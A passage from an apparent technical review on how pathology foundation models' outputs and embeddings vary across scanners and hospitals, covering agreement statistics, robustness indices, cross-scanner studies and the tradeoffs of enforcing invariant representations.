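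All scans of a specimen need to go into the same split, as they did in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. Otherwise the test set would contain tissue that the model had already been trained on, in slightly different colours. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which placing tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated the results by up to 41 percentage points.

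A rescanning test with few patients also leaves the rate of changed results uncertain. If 5 of 50 patients' slides get a different result on the second scanner, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 22%. With 38 of 384, it runs from 7% to 13%. Even if none of 30 slides gets a different result, the true rate could be almost 10%.

### Eight slides on two scanners

The ten slides at the start had scores between 0 and 1, but the next example uses logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities. The threshold is a logit of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Scanner B lowers every logit by 0.8.

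| Slide | True status | Logit, A | Logit, B | Result, A | Result, B | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 2.0 | 1.2 | positive | positive | 0.25 |
| 2 | positive | 1.2 | 0.4 | positive | positive | 0.50 |
| 3 | positive | 0.6 | −0.2 | positive | negative | 2.00 |
| 4 | positive | 0.3 | −0.5 | positive | negative | 4.00 |
| 5 | negative | −0.2 | −1.0 | negative | negative | 0.67 |
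| 6 | negative | −0.5 | −1.3 | negative | negative | 0.44 |
| 7 | negative | −1.1 | −1.9 | negative | negative | 0.27 |
| 8 | negative | −2.0 | −2.8 | negative | negative | 0.17 |

On each scanner, every positive slide scores above every negative one, so the AUC is 1 on both. But sensitivity falls from 4/4 on scanner A to 2/4 on scanner B.

**Percent agreement** is the share of cases that get the same result on both scanners, here six of eight, or 75%. It is easy to understand, but two scanners that gave random results would also agree on many cases.

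**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scanner A gives a positive result for 4 of the 8 slides and scanner B for 2. By chance, both would be positive with probability 4/8 × 2/8 and both negative with probability 4/8 × 6/8, for a total of 0.5. The observed agreement is 0.75, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.50.

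**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to any number of scanners. Here $p_o$ is the share of scanner pairs that agree on a case, averaged over all cases. With five scanners, a case with four positive results and one negative has 6 agreeing pairs out of 10 and contributes 0.6. To get $p_e$, Fleiss' kappa pools the results from all scanners. In the earlier two-scanner example, 6 of 16 results are positive, so $p_e$ is (6/16)² + (10/16)², or 0.53, and kappa is 0.47. This is slightly lower than Cohen's kappa because pooling doesn't account for scanner B giving fewer positive results.

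No version of kappa shows the direction of the disagreements, but a cross-table of the two scanners' results does. In the example, both changes go from positive to negative, which points to a shift in the scores rather than random noise. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a published study protocol for prostate biopsies, requires such tables. It also requires kappa and the percentage of slides with different results for each pair of scanners, based on 287 slides scanned on five devices. An average across all pairs can hide one bad pair. In *SCORPION*, a conventional network outlined cancer on the same tissue with an average overlap of 85% between scanners, but 76% for the worst pair.

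### Comparing scores without a threshold

Agreement depends on the threshold and on how many cases lie near it. The coefficient of variation (CoV) avoids thresholds. For each case $m$ of $M$, it divides the standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of the scores across scanners by the size of their mean $\mu_m$:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}$$

The coefficient of variation (CoV) makes sense for quantities with a true zero. *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1)* applies it to the percentage of tumour cells that carry a certain protein, measured on six slides with ten scans on each of two scanners. A CoV of 0.1 means the percentage typically varies by a tenth of its mean.

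A logit has no such zero, since 0 only means even odds. Slides 1 and 4 both shift by 0.8, but the CoV is 0.25 for slide 1 and 4.0 for slide 4, because slide 4's two logits average −0.1. Slides 3 and 4 account for 72% of the total CoV. They are also the two slides whose results change, so the CoV is high for cases near the threshold, but only because the threshold is 0. If the developer adds 3 to every logit and moves the threshold to 3, every result stays the same, but the average CoV falls from 1.04 to 0.22.

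*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* uses the coefficient of variation (CoV) of logits to compare five encoders on predicting a lung cancer mutation, with 224 test specimens and six scanners. It uses the CoV rather than the standard deviation because models differ in the overall scale of their scores. The values range from 0.324 for H-Optimus-0 to 0.450 for Prov-GigaPath. They show that scores vary with the scanner, but a few specimens with mean logits near zero could change the ranking. The CoV also depends on the head. Four ways of combining the tiles, all with H-Optimus-0 as the encoder, gave values from 0.251 to 0.338.

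Dividing the shift by the spread of scores between patients also removes the effect of scale, and it avoids the problem at zero. In the eight-slide example, the result is 0.8/1.19, or 0.67, and it stays the same if the developer adds a constant to every score.

A plot of each slide's score on scanner B against its score on scanner A shows most of what the summary numbers leave out. Slides with identical scores would lie on the diagonal, but these eight lie on a parallel line 0.8 logits below it. If the plot uses probabilities instead, the line becomes a curve that is furthest from the diagonal in the middle. Slide 4 drops from 0.57 to 0.38, while slide 8 drops only from 0.12 to 0.06. A separate threshold for each scanner can correct a smooth shift like this one, but not scatter around the curve, where some slides move up and others down.

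A correlation coefficient measures only the scatter, so it is 1 for the eight logits even though two patients get a different result. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* therefore also reports the average difference. MSIntuit screens colorectal cancer slides for signs of a defect in DNA repair. When the same slides were scanned on two scanners, its AUC was 0.88 both times. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 and differed by 0.01 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.09. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs reached a correlation of only 0.82 in the same test.

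Scanning itself introduces some variation, so a test should include repeat scans on one device. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* found a squared correlation above 0.99 between repeat scans on the same scanner and above 0.94 between different scanners.

### Fourteen encoders on five scanners

In January 2026, Thiringer and colleagues applied several of these measures to their 384 breast tumours from Stockholm. They trained heads for five tasks: predicting oestrogen receptor status, progesterone receptor status, HER2 status (HER2 is a protein that some breast cancer drugs target), tumour grade in two classes, and tumour grade in three. For each encoder and task, they trained ten heads on slides from TCGA, each with a different random seed and a different 80% of the training data. They then ran every head on all five scans of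 the Stockholm slides.

To keep other differences from affecting the comparison, the researchers rescaled all images to the same pixel size. They removed blurred tiles from the training slides but not from the test slides, because the blur filter would have discarded different tissue on different scanners. Two of the five scanners were separate devices of the same Hamamatsu model, which served as a control. If outputs had differed as much between these two as between scanners from different manufacturers, the scanner model could not have been the cause.

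AUCs were similar across scanners, except that many encoders did consistently worse on tumour grade with the Grundium Ocus20, the only device limited to 20× magnification.

The results for individual patients were less stable. Fleiss' kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on oestrogen receptors. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on captioned images, were the most consistent encoders on every task except HER2, and their embeddings also varied less between scanners.

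The two ends of that range come from different tasks, and kappa depends on how common positive results are. If half of all results were positive in the best case, a kappa of 0.85 would mean that two scanners disagree on 7.5% of slides and that a positive result on one has a 92.5% chance of recurring on the other. If 8.8% of HER2 results were positive, matching the true share of HER2-positive tumours in the collection, a kappa of 0.4 would mean disagreement on 9.6% of slides, only slightly more than in the best case. But a positive result would have just a 45% chance of recurring, which is a serious weakness if that result decides who gets a drug.

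To show how the probabilities shifted, Thiringer and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the score plot for each encoder and pair of scanners. They used LOWESS, which fits each part of the curve mainly to nearby points, and repeated the fit on random halves of the slides to see how far the curve could move by chance. The curves for the two Hamamatsu scanners lay almost on the diagonal, but those for most other pairs deviated from it systematically.

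The paper calls this a loss of calibration, but its plots compare scanners with each other, not with the patients' true status. A model that is equally overconfident on both scanners would therefore lie on the diagonal. Still, if the average probability for the same patients differs between two scanners, at most one of the averages can match the true share of positive cases.

Thiringer and colleagues conclude that no encoder was reliably robust. The slides came from one hospital and one type of cancer, and all heads had the same design, so the exact values may not apply elsewhere.

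### High agreement from a poor model

ResNet-IN, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, is an exception to the pattern on HER2. It had low AUCs on all tasks but relatively high agreement between scanners on HER2. Thiringer and colleagues think this is probably because HER2-positive tumours are rare. A head that gives almost every slide the majority result produces results that agree across scanners but are of little use.

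This explanation fits percent agreement better than it fits kappa. Suppose a head gives a positive result for 5 of 100 slides on each of two scanners, and no slide is positive on both. Agreement is 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. If half the results on each scanner were positive, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. When all results are negative, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

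So a high kappa requires some slides to get the minority result repeatedly. If four of the five slides called positive are the same on both scanners, agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.79. Kappa doesn't use the true status, so those slides need not be HER2-positive. A head that responds to an irrelevant but stable property of the tissue could therefore get a high kappa, and that may be what happened with ResNet-IN. Anyone who reports kappa should also report AUC or sensitivity.

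### Better agreement on prostate biopsies

Results were more favourable on the Iraqi prostate slides. The measure was weighted kappa, which suits ordered grades because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between grades, so on the ISUP scale, which grades prostate cancer from 1 to 5, a change from grade 2 to grade 4 counts four times as much as a change from 2 to 3.

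| Model | ISUP grade | Gleason score |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| Virchow2 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Network trained only for this task | 0.956 | 0.941 |

These are averages over the three pairs of scanners. For comparison, pairs of pathologists who graded 59 of the slides reached an average weighted kappa of 0.80 for ISUP grade. By this measure, changing the scanner altered the grade less than changing the pathologist did.

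The values are not directly comparable with those from the breast tumours. Quadratic weights penalise shifts of one grade only lightly, and these were the most common kind. Also, almost half of the prostate slides were benign, and these easy cases raise the values. Compared with one pathologist, for example, the task-specific network scored 0.869 on all slides but only 0.640 on the malignant ones. Part of the difference may still be real, because the prostate heads were trained on 51,247 slides and the breast heads on at most 825.

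Even when average agreement is high, some cases still get different answers. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) shows one such case from the same hospital, with a different model. Three pathologists put a biopsy in grade group 5, the highest. The model also gave grade group 5 for the Leica and Grundium scans, but grade group 4 for the Hamamatsu scan.

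### Are sarcoma models more robust?

Chai and colleagues call the robustness of several foundation models to staining and scanning encouraging, which seems to contradict the Stockholm results. They trained heads to distinguish 14 types of sarcoma and similar tumours, using slides that one London hospital had stained and scanned on an Aperio device. They tested the heads on other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at many hospitals but scanned on the same type of device. They report accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

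| Model | Home slides | Slides from many hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

A loss of 6 to 10 percentage points looks encouraging next to the 35 lost by ResNet50, a conventional network. Adding 121 slides from other hospitals to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5. The two test sets contain different patients, so comparing them tests performance at a held-out site but does not isolate the effect of staining.

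To test the effect of the scanner, they used paired slides in training rather than in testing. They scanned eight tumours of each type on three devices, trained one head per device, and tested all three heads on the same 280 Aperio scans. TITAN and UNI-v2 were about equally accurate whichever device the training images came from. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 did noticeably worse when the training images came from the two non-Aperio devices.

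This experiment shows whether a laboratory can use a head trained on another scanner's images, but because every test slide was scanned on an Aperio, it does not show whether a patient's result changes when the same slide is scanned on a different scanner. Equal accuracy would not show this either, because two heads that are each right on 90% of the 280 slides may agree on all of them or disagree on as many as 56.

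The type of output probably also matters. A sarcoma head picks the highest of 14 scores, so a scanner effect that raises or lowers all 14 equally doesn't change its answer. A receptor head in Stockholm compares one probability with a fixed threshold, so a small shift can change the result of a borderline case.

The two groups agree more than their summaries suggest. Chai and colleagues also call scanner differences a dominant source of lost performance, and neither group considers the models fully insensitive to the scanner. But they differ on which encoders are most robust. CONCHv1.5 was among the most consistent in Stockholm but lost accuracy when the training scanner changed in London, whereas a later version of UNI did well in London and was less consistent than CONCHv1.5 in Stockholm. A hospital therefore still has to run its own test of an encoder that proved robust on another task.

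Chai and colleagues are releasing the collection that was stained at 30 hospitals and scanned on three devices. They used it to examine colours and embeddings, but researchers could also use it to count directly how often a tumour's diagnosis changes with the laboratory or the scanner. The collection covers only 14 tumours.

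## Measuring how much of the site a model's embeddings record

Output tests show that a result changes with the scanner, but not whether the encoder, the head or the threshold is responsible. Tests on embeddings isolate the encoder. They need no trained head, and most need no diagnoses, so a hospital can run them before it has chosen a task. If two scans of a slide have almost the same embedding but different results, the slide was probably close to the threshold or the head is unusually sensitive. If the embeddings are far apart, the difference comes from the encoder or the images.

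These tests cannot show that any patient gets a wrong result. A difference between two embeddings changes the head's output only through its component along the head's weights $w$, so a large difference can leave the result unchanged and a small one can alter it.

### Predicting the site from the embedding

A site probe is a classifier that predicts the site from a frozen embedding, like the one Sharma and Tapadiva trained on blood cells. Its data needs the same mix of classes from every site, and all patches from one slide have to stay in the same split, because a classifier can also identify individual slides from their embeddings. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from a single hospital. A classifier identified the correct slide from the embedding of a small patch 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Biological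 differences explain part of that accuracy, since each slide came from a different patient.

Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen probed ten pathology models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear probe predicted the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches but was less accurate on the cancer type. With Phikon-v2, for example, its accuracy was 99% for the centre and 83% for the cancer type.

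Embeddings of brain scans also record the site. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied BrainLM and SwiFT, two models of functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. On ADHD-200, a collection from nine sites, a linear probe on BrainLM embeddings correctly predicted the site for 94% of people and the diagnosis for 67%. For SwiFT, the figures were 89% and 71%. One of the three batches from Peking formed its own cluster, although the scanner and settings had not changed.

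Tao and colleagues then took two of the sites and varied which people came from where. Within a single site, SwiFT embeddings predicted the diagnosis with 77% and 72% accuracy, and pooling the two sites lowered this to 61%. When all the patients came from one site and all the healthy people from the other, accuracy rose to 100%. It was also 100% when the sites swapped roles. A classifier could separate the two sites perfectly among healthy people alone, so it did not need any sign of the disorder to get that score. (The percentages fit test groups of only 26 and 25 people, so the loss from pooling is uncertain.)

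The same group also showed that a linear probe can miss site information. They applied ComBat, which aligns the average and spread of each site's data, to the BrainLM embeddings. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 29%, but a probe that can draw curved boundaries between sites still reached 64%. Testing whether a site signature has been removed therefore requires more than a linear probe.

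A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to an encoder's quality. In the prostate test, the probe identified the source slide from Virchow2's embeddings with 81% accuracy, among the lowest of the encoders tested. But when Ebbert and Della Corte used Virchow2 to classify tissue on held-out slides, it was right for only 47% of patches, about the same as always choosing the most common tissue pattern. HistoEncoder, a prostate-specific encoder, had both the highest probe accuracy, at 90%, and the highest accuracy in classifying tissue on held-out slides, at 60%.

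### Comparing site with class: the robustness index

De Jong and colleagues wanted a measure of whether tissue or hospital has more influence on the embedding. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its class, here the cancer type, and how many shared its medical centre. Their robustness index divides one total by the other, summed over all patches:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same class}}{\text{neighbours from the same site}}$$

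Later the group joined researchers at BIFOLD to build PathoROB, which uses a different formula. It counts only neighbours that share exactly one of the two properties. SO stands for same class, other site, and OS for other class, same site:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Suppose that of a patch's 50 neighbours, 30 share its class, 25 share its site and 22 share both.

| | Same site | Other site | Total |
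|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 22 | 8 (SO) | 30 |
| Other class | 3 (OS) | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The first form gives 30/25, or 1.2, and the second gives 8/11, or 0.73. The 22 neighbours that share both properties could be close for either reason, so they don't show which property matters more. The first form counts them in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1, while the second form leaves them out. If 24 neighbours shared both properties and the totals stayed at 30 and 25, the first form would still give 1.2, but the second would rise to 6/7, or 0.86.

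For the same set of neighbours, the first form exceeds 1 exactly when the second exceeds 0.5. Exceeding these thresholds does not mean that an embedding is good, because the score of an embedding of random numbers depends on the data set. It would be about 1 in de Jong's collection, but with two classes and five equally large sites it would be 2.5 on the first form and 0.8 on the second. Index values can therefore be compared between encoders on one data set, but not between data sets.

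Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h (a successor to UNI) scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. To examine the causes of errors, the group classified patches by their nearest neighbours and, for each misclassified breast or colon patch, looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. By chance, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch, but for Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

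### A low index and wrong diagnoses

The full PathoROB study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It covers 20 models and about 100,000 patches in 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a probe could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. Ebbert and Della Corte cite index values from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust.

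The study also links low robustness to serious diagnostic errors. It reports that these errors became considerably less likely when the researchers chose a more robust model or corrected the embeddings afterwards. The test resembles the two-hospital example with 90% and 10% malignant slides. The researchers train heads on data in which hospital and diagnosis are increasingly correlated, until the hospital determines the diagnosis, and measure how much accuracy the heads lose.

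*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) repeated this test with 20 encoders on three data sets. Encoders with a higher index kept more of their accuracy (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92). The test used individual patches, but a deployed head usually combines thousands of them. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found the same kind of loss in whole-slide predictions, though attention-based aggregators of the kind used in Stockholm generally lost less accuracy than the alternatives.

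In both studies, the researchers introduced the shortcut deliberately. Their results show how much an encoder's site signature can harm performance when using it helps a model fit the training data. With the same encoder, a head trained on well-balanced data may be affected much less.

### A robustness margin for every sample

Grisi and colleagues noticed that the second form of the index leaves out many samples. They used 20,400 patches from Camelyon, a tumour-detection collection that is one of PathoROB's sources. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours that best classifies the tissue, which was 11 here. Most patches had no SO or OS neighbour among their nearest 11, because the nearest 11 usually shared both the patch's class and its site. Only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to an encoder's index, and the contributing patches differed between encoders.

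Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), searches outwards until it has found five neighbours of each kind. It then compares their average cosine distances:

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

If a patch is 0.30 away from other-class patches from the same site and 0.20 away from same-class patches from other sites, its margin is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.30 + 0.20), or 0.2. A positive margin means the patch's embedding reflects class more strongly than site, and a negative margin means the reverse.

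On Camelyon, Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median margin, 0.20, and the median was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders. Even with Virchow2, the margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches, compared with 23% for CONCH and 99% for Hibou-L. For every encoder, the average margin over the worst tenth of patches was negative. A hospital could check whether such patches come mostly from one scanner or one rare tumour, although Grisi and colleagues have not yet tried this.

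CRoMa adds little as a way to rank encoders. On Camelyon, its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the index's ranking. A site probe that classifies each patch by its nearest neighbours also produced almost the same order, with a correlation of −0.94 between its accuracy and the median margin. This kind of probe loses accuracy when tissue affects the distances between embeddings more than site does, whereas a linear probe can identify the site even from a minor component of the embedding.

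CRoMa and the index both require a label for every site and class. Neither can separate the scanner's influence from that of staining, surgical technique and patients, and a test on a held-out hospital cannot do so either.

### Distances between scans of the same slide

Scanning the same slides on different scanners isolates the scanner's effect on the embeddings and requires no class labels. In the Stockholm study, Thiringer and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tiles in each scan to get one vector per slide and scanner. They calculated several measures for each pair of scanners, including these three.

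**Cosine distance** compares the directions of a slide's two vectors:

$$d(h_A, h_B) = 1 - \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A \rVert\,\lVert h_B \rVert}$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The study reports the average over all 384 slides.

**The nearest-neighbour match rate** is the share of slides scanned on scanner A whose nearest neighbour among all slides scanned on scanner B is the same slide. Random guessing would match one slide in 384. The rate depends on the number of candidates, so it isn't directly comparable with results from papers such as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, which uses 256.

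**The Mantel correlation** compares the overall arrangement of patients on two scanners. It correlates the distances between all 73,536 pairs of patients on scanner A with the distances between the same pairs on scanner B. A value near 1 means that patients who are similar on one scanner are also similar on the other.

Comparing the three measures can suggest a remedy. If a scanner shifts every embedding by roughly the same amount in the same direction, the cosine distance rises, but the match rate and the Mantel correlation can stay high. A separate threshold for that scanner may be enough in this case. If each slide's embedding shifts in its own direction, all three measures get worse.

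CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were among the best encoders on all three measures. The encoders differed most visibly in match rate. CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides between the Grundium Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, while Phikon-v2 matched only 25.8%. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate H-Optimus-0 and explicitly intended to be robust, had the highest Mantel correlation, and Virchow had the lowest. UNI and UNI2-h had the largest cosine distances. Every encoder had an almost perfect match rate between the two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model.

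ResNet-IN, the encoder trained on ordinary photographs, would have looked like one of the most robust models on cosine distance alone, but it was near the bottom on the other two measures. Thiringer and colleagues found that this was because all its embeddings were close together. Distances between different patients on the same scanner were smaller for ResNet-IN than for any other encoder. A cosine distance between scans therefore means little without the distance between patients. In an invented example, a distance of 0.02 between two scans of a slide is poor if different patients are only 0.01 apart, while a distance of 0.10 is good if they are 0.40 apart.

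The embedding results broadly matched the agreement between final predictions. One exception was H-Optimus-1, whose predictions agreed better across scanners than expected from its embeddings, so training a head can remove part of the scanner's effect.

### Does more training data make an encoder robust?

Findings on scale differ between PathoROB and the Stockholm study. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between training set size and robustness in PathoROB. Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and the amount of training data, model size or model age. UNI2-h was not consistently better than UNI, and CTransPath, a much smaller model from 2022, beat the H-Optimus models in several comparisons. Virchow2, trained on more slides than any other encoder in the study, was among the weakest on most embedding measures.

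The table sets the Camelyon results from Grisi and colleagues beside those from Stockholm.

| Encoder | Slides in pretraining | Index | Median CRoMa | Five scanners in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 | 0.20 | Weak on most measures |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.75 | 0.16 | Lowest Mantel correlation |
| H0-mini | About 500,000, mostly through its teacher | 0.74 | 0.17 | Highest Mantel correlation |
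| CONCHv1.5 | Not published | 0.77 | 0.19 | Strong on all measures |
| CONCH | About 20,000, plus captioned images | 0.66 | 0.20 | Strong on all measures |
| UNI | About 100,000 | 0.11 | −0.03 | Among the largest cosine distances |
| Phikon-v2 | About 58,000 | 0.02 | −0.21 | Lowest match rate |

The two kinds of test give different results mainly for the two Virchow models. The CONCH models and H0-mini do well on both, and Phikon-v2 does poorly on both.

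The most likely reason is that the match rate requires finer distinctions than the index. The index on Camelyon compares a hospital's influence with the difference between tumour and normal tissue, whereas the match rate compares a scanner's influence with the smaller difference between two breast tumours. Suppose an encoder places tumour and normal tissue 10 units apart and different patients with the same diagnosis 1 unit apart, and a change of scanner moves each slide 3 units in a direction of its own. The index is then close to 1, because no patch of the other class is nearby, but the match rate is poor, because many other patients are closer than the slide's own second scan. Virchow2 may be such an encoder.

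PathoROB's hospitals vary in staining, laboratory routine and scanner, whereas the Stockholm slides vary only in scanner. *HERO* (2026) points out that every private archive has its own mix of stains and scanners, so an encoder could handle new stains well but new scanners badly, depending on its training archive. The first Virchow model may be unusually sensitive to scanners, since it was the only encoder to separate the two Hamamatsu devices.

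That separation was faint in single tiles and became clearer after averaging, which suggests a third cause. Averaging thousands of tiles cancels much of the variation between them but keeps any shift they all share, so it can make a scanner's effect look larger than it does in PathoROB, which works with single patches. Since Thiringer and colleagues averaged the tiles for every encoder, this would explain Virchow2's low rank only if its scanner shift is unusually uniform across tiles.

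The correlation with scale, 0.69 across 20 models, allows for large exceptions, and training sets tend to grow along with model size and the variety of the data. BIFOLD also names models that combine images with text among the best. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* found that the two vision-language models it tested, CONCH and KEEP, were the least dominated by the medical centre. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from either the varied images in medical publications or the captions, but their experiment could not separate the two. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) adds evidence against size alone as the explanation. It tested whether encoders recognise similar tissue across domains, and pathology models trained on more than 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer.

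The number of training slides is therefore a weak reason to choose an encoder. A hospital that wants to separate tumour from normal tissue can use the robustness index to make a first selection. Grading tumours, predicting receptor status and searching for similar patients depend on smaller differences, so rescanning a few hundred of the hospital's own slides is a more relevant test for those tasks.

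## When consistency costs accuracy, and how to require both

A developer who finds a strong site signature in an encoder can require embeddings or outputs to have the same distribution at every site, so that no probe can tell the sites apart. Alternatively, the developer can require the same case to get the same output whichever laboratory records it. Papers call both "invariance", but the first requirement can force a model to make mistakes when the sites treat different patients, while the second usually doesn't.

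### Equal distributions and unequal prevalence

Take a cancer centre where 50% of slides show cancer and a screening clinic where 10% do. If the embeddings have the same distribution at both, any head gives a positive result for the same share of slides, $r$, at each. At the centre, at least $|0.5 - r|$ of the results must be wrong, because that is the gap between the share called positive and the share that is positive. At the clinic, at least $|r - 0.1|$ must be wrong. Whatever the value of $r$,

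$$\text{error}_{\text{centre}} + \text{error}_{\text{clinic}} \;\ge\; |0.5 - r| + |r - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.40.$$

Suppose 50% of slides at a cancer centre and 10% at a clinic show cancer, and a classification head must call the same fraction $r$ of slides positive at both sites. If $r$ is 0.3, the head misses at least 20 cancers per 100 slides at the centre and raises at least 20 false alarms per 100 at the clinic. If $r$ is 0.1, it can classify every clinic slide correctly, but it misses at least 40 cancers per 100 slides at the centre. Requiring equal output distributions therefore rules out a perfect head, which would call 50% of slides positive at the centre and 10% at the clinic.

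Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a model gives the same share of positive results at two sites, its error rates at those sites sum to at least the difference in prevalence. At least one site therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. They wrote the theorem for groups of people, such as men and women, but the arithmetic is the same for hospitals. If the shares are only roughly equal, the error rates sum to at least the difference in prevalence minus the difference in positive shares. For example, if prevalence differs by 0.40 and the model gives 35% positive results at the centre and 15% at the clinic, the minimum sum is 0.20.

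Their experiment shows how the loss of accuracy can grow. They trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. A second network learned to predict gender from the first one's embeddings, and a penalty trained the first network to make that harder. Without the penalty, the shares of positive predictions differed by 0.189 and the two error rates summed to 0.275. A strong penalty cut the difference to 0.032 and raised the sum to 0.295. A penalty ten times stronger cut the difference only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360.

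Requiring equal error rates across sites is safer, because a perfect predictor can meet that requirement even when prevalence differs, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out. But a positive result can still be less trustworthy at one site than at another. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90% at each site, 90% of positive results are correct at the centre and 50% at the clinic.

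Patient populations differ across hospitals in more than disease prevalence. If one hospital scans mostly older people, a method that makes brain-scan embeddings identical across hospitals removes part of the effect of age as well as the effect of the scanner. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends testing together both whether a classifier can still identify the site and whether the image features are still associated with relevant biological variables.

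### Two bounds on the error at a new site

Much of the work on aligning distributions goes back to a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It limits the error $\varepsilon_T$ at a new site, the target, for a head $h$ trained at another site, the source. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every head in a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear heads, satisfies

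$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

| Term | Meaning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | Error at the source site | Labelled source cases |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | Take any two heads and compare how often they disagree at each site; this is the largest difference between the sites | Unlabelled cases from both sites |
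| The square-root term | Allowance for finite samples, with $m'$ unlabelled cases per site and $d$ measuring how flexible the class of heads is | None beyond those cases |
| $\lambda$ | Smallest combined error on both sites that any single head can reach | Labelled cases from both sites |

If $\lambda$ is large, no head works well at both sites, and we cannot expect training on source labels alone to produce a good head for the target.

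For linear heads, if a linear probe separates two sites with 99% accuracy, the second term is at least 0.98, so the theorem allows almost any error at the new site. This doesn't mean the model will fail there. For a linear head on a 1,024-number embedding, with 10,000 unlabelled cases per site, the third term is about 5.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 61 million cases per site. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what affects error than for calculating how much to expect.

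Making the embeddings identical sets the second term to zero but can raise $\lambda$, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In their example, each case is a single number. Source cases lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target cases lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. One rule, "positive between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies every case at both sites correctly, so $\lambda$ is 0. Adding 1 to every source case and subtracting 1 from every target case spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no probe can separate them. But source cases are now positive above 0.5 and target cases below it, so every head's two error rates sum to exactly 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels would not notice the increase, because calculating $\lambda$ requires those labels,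 as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out.

The same paper by Zhao and colleagues also gives a lower bound on the combined error. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Write $d_{JS}(Y)$ for the distance between the two sites' label distributions and $d_{JS}(Z)$ for the distance between their embeddings. If $d_{JS}(Y) \ge d_{JS}(Z)$, then

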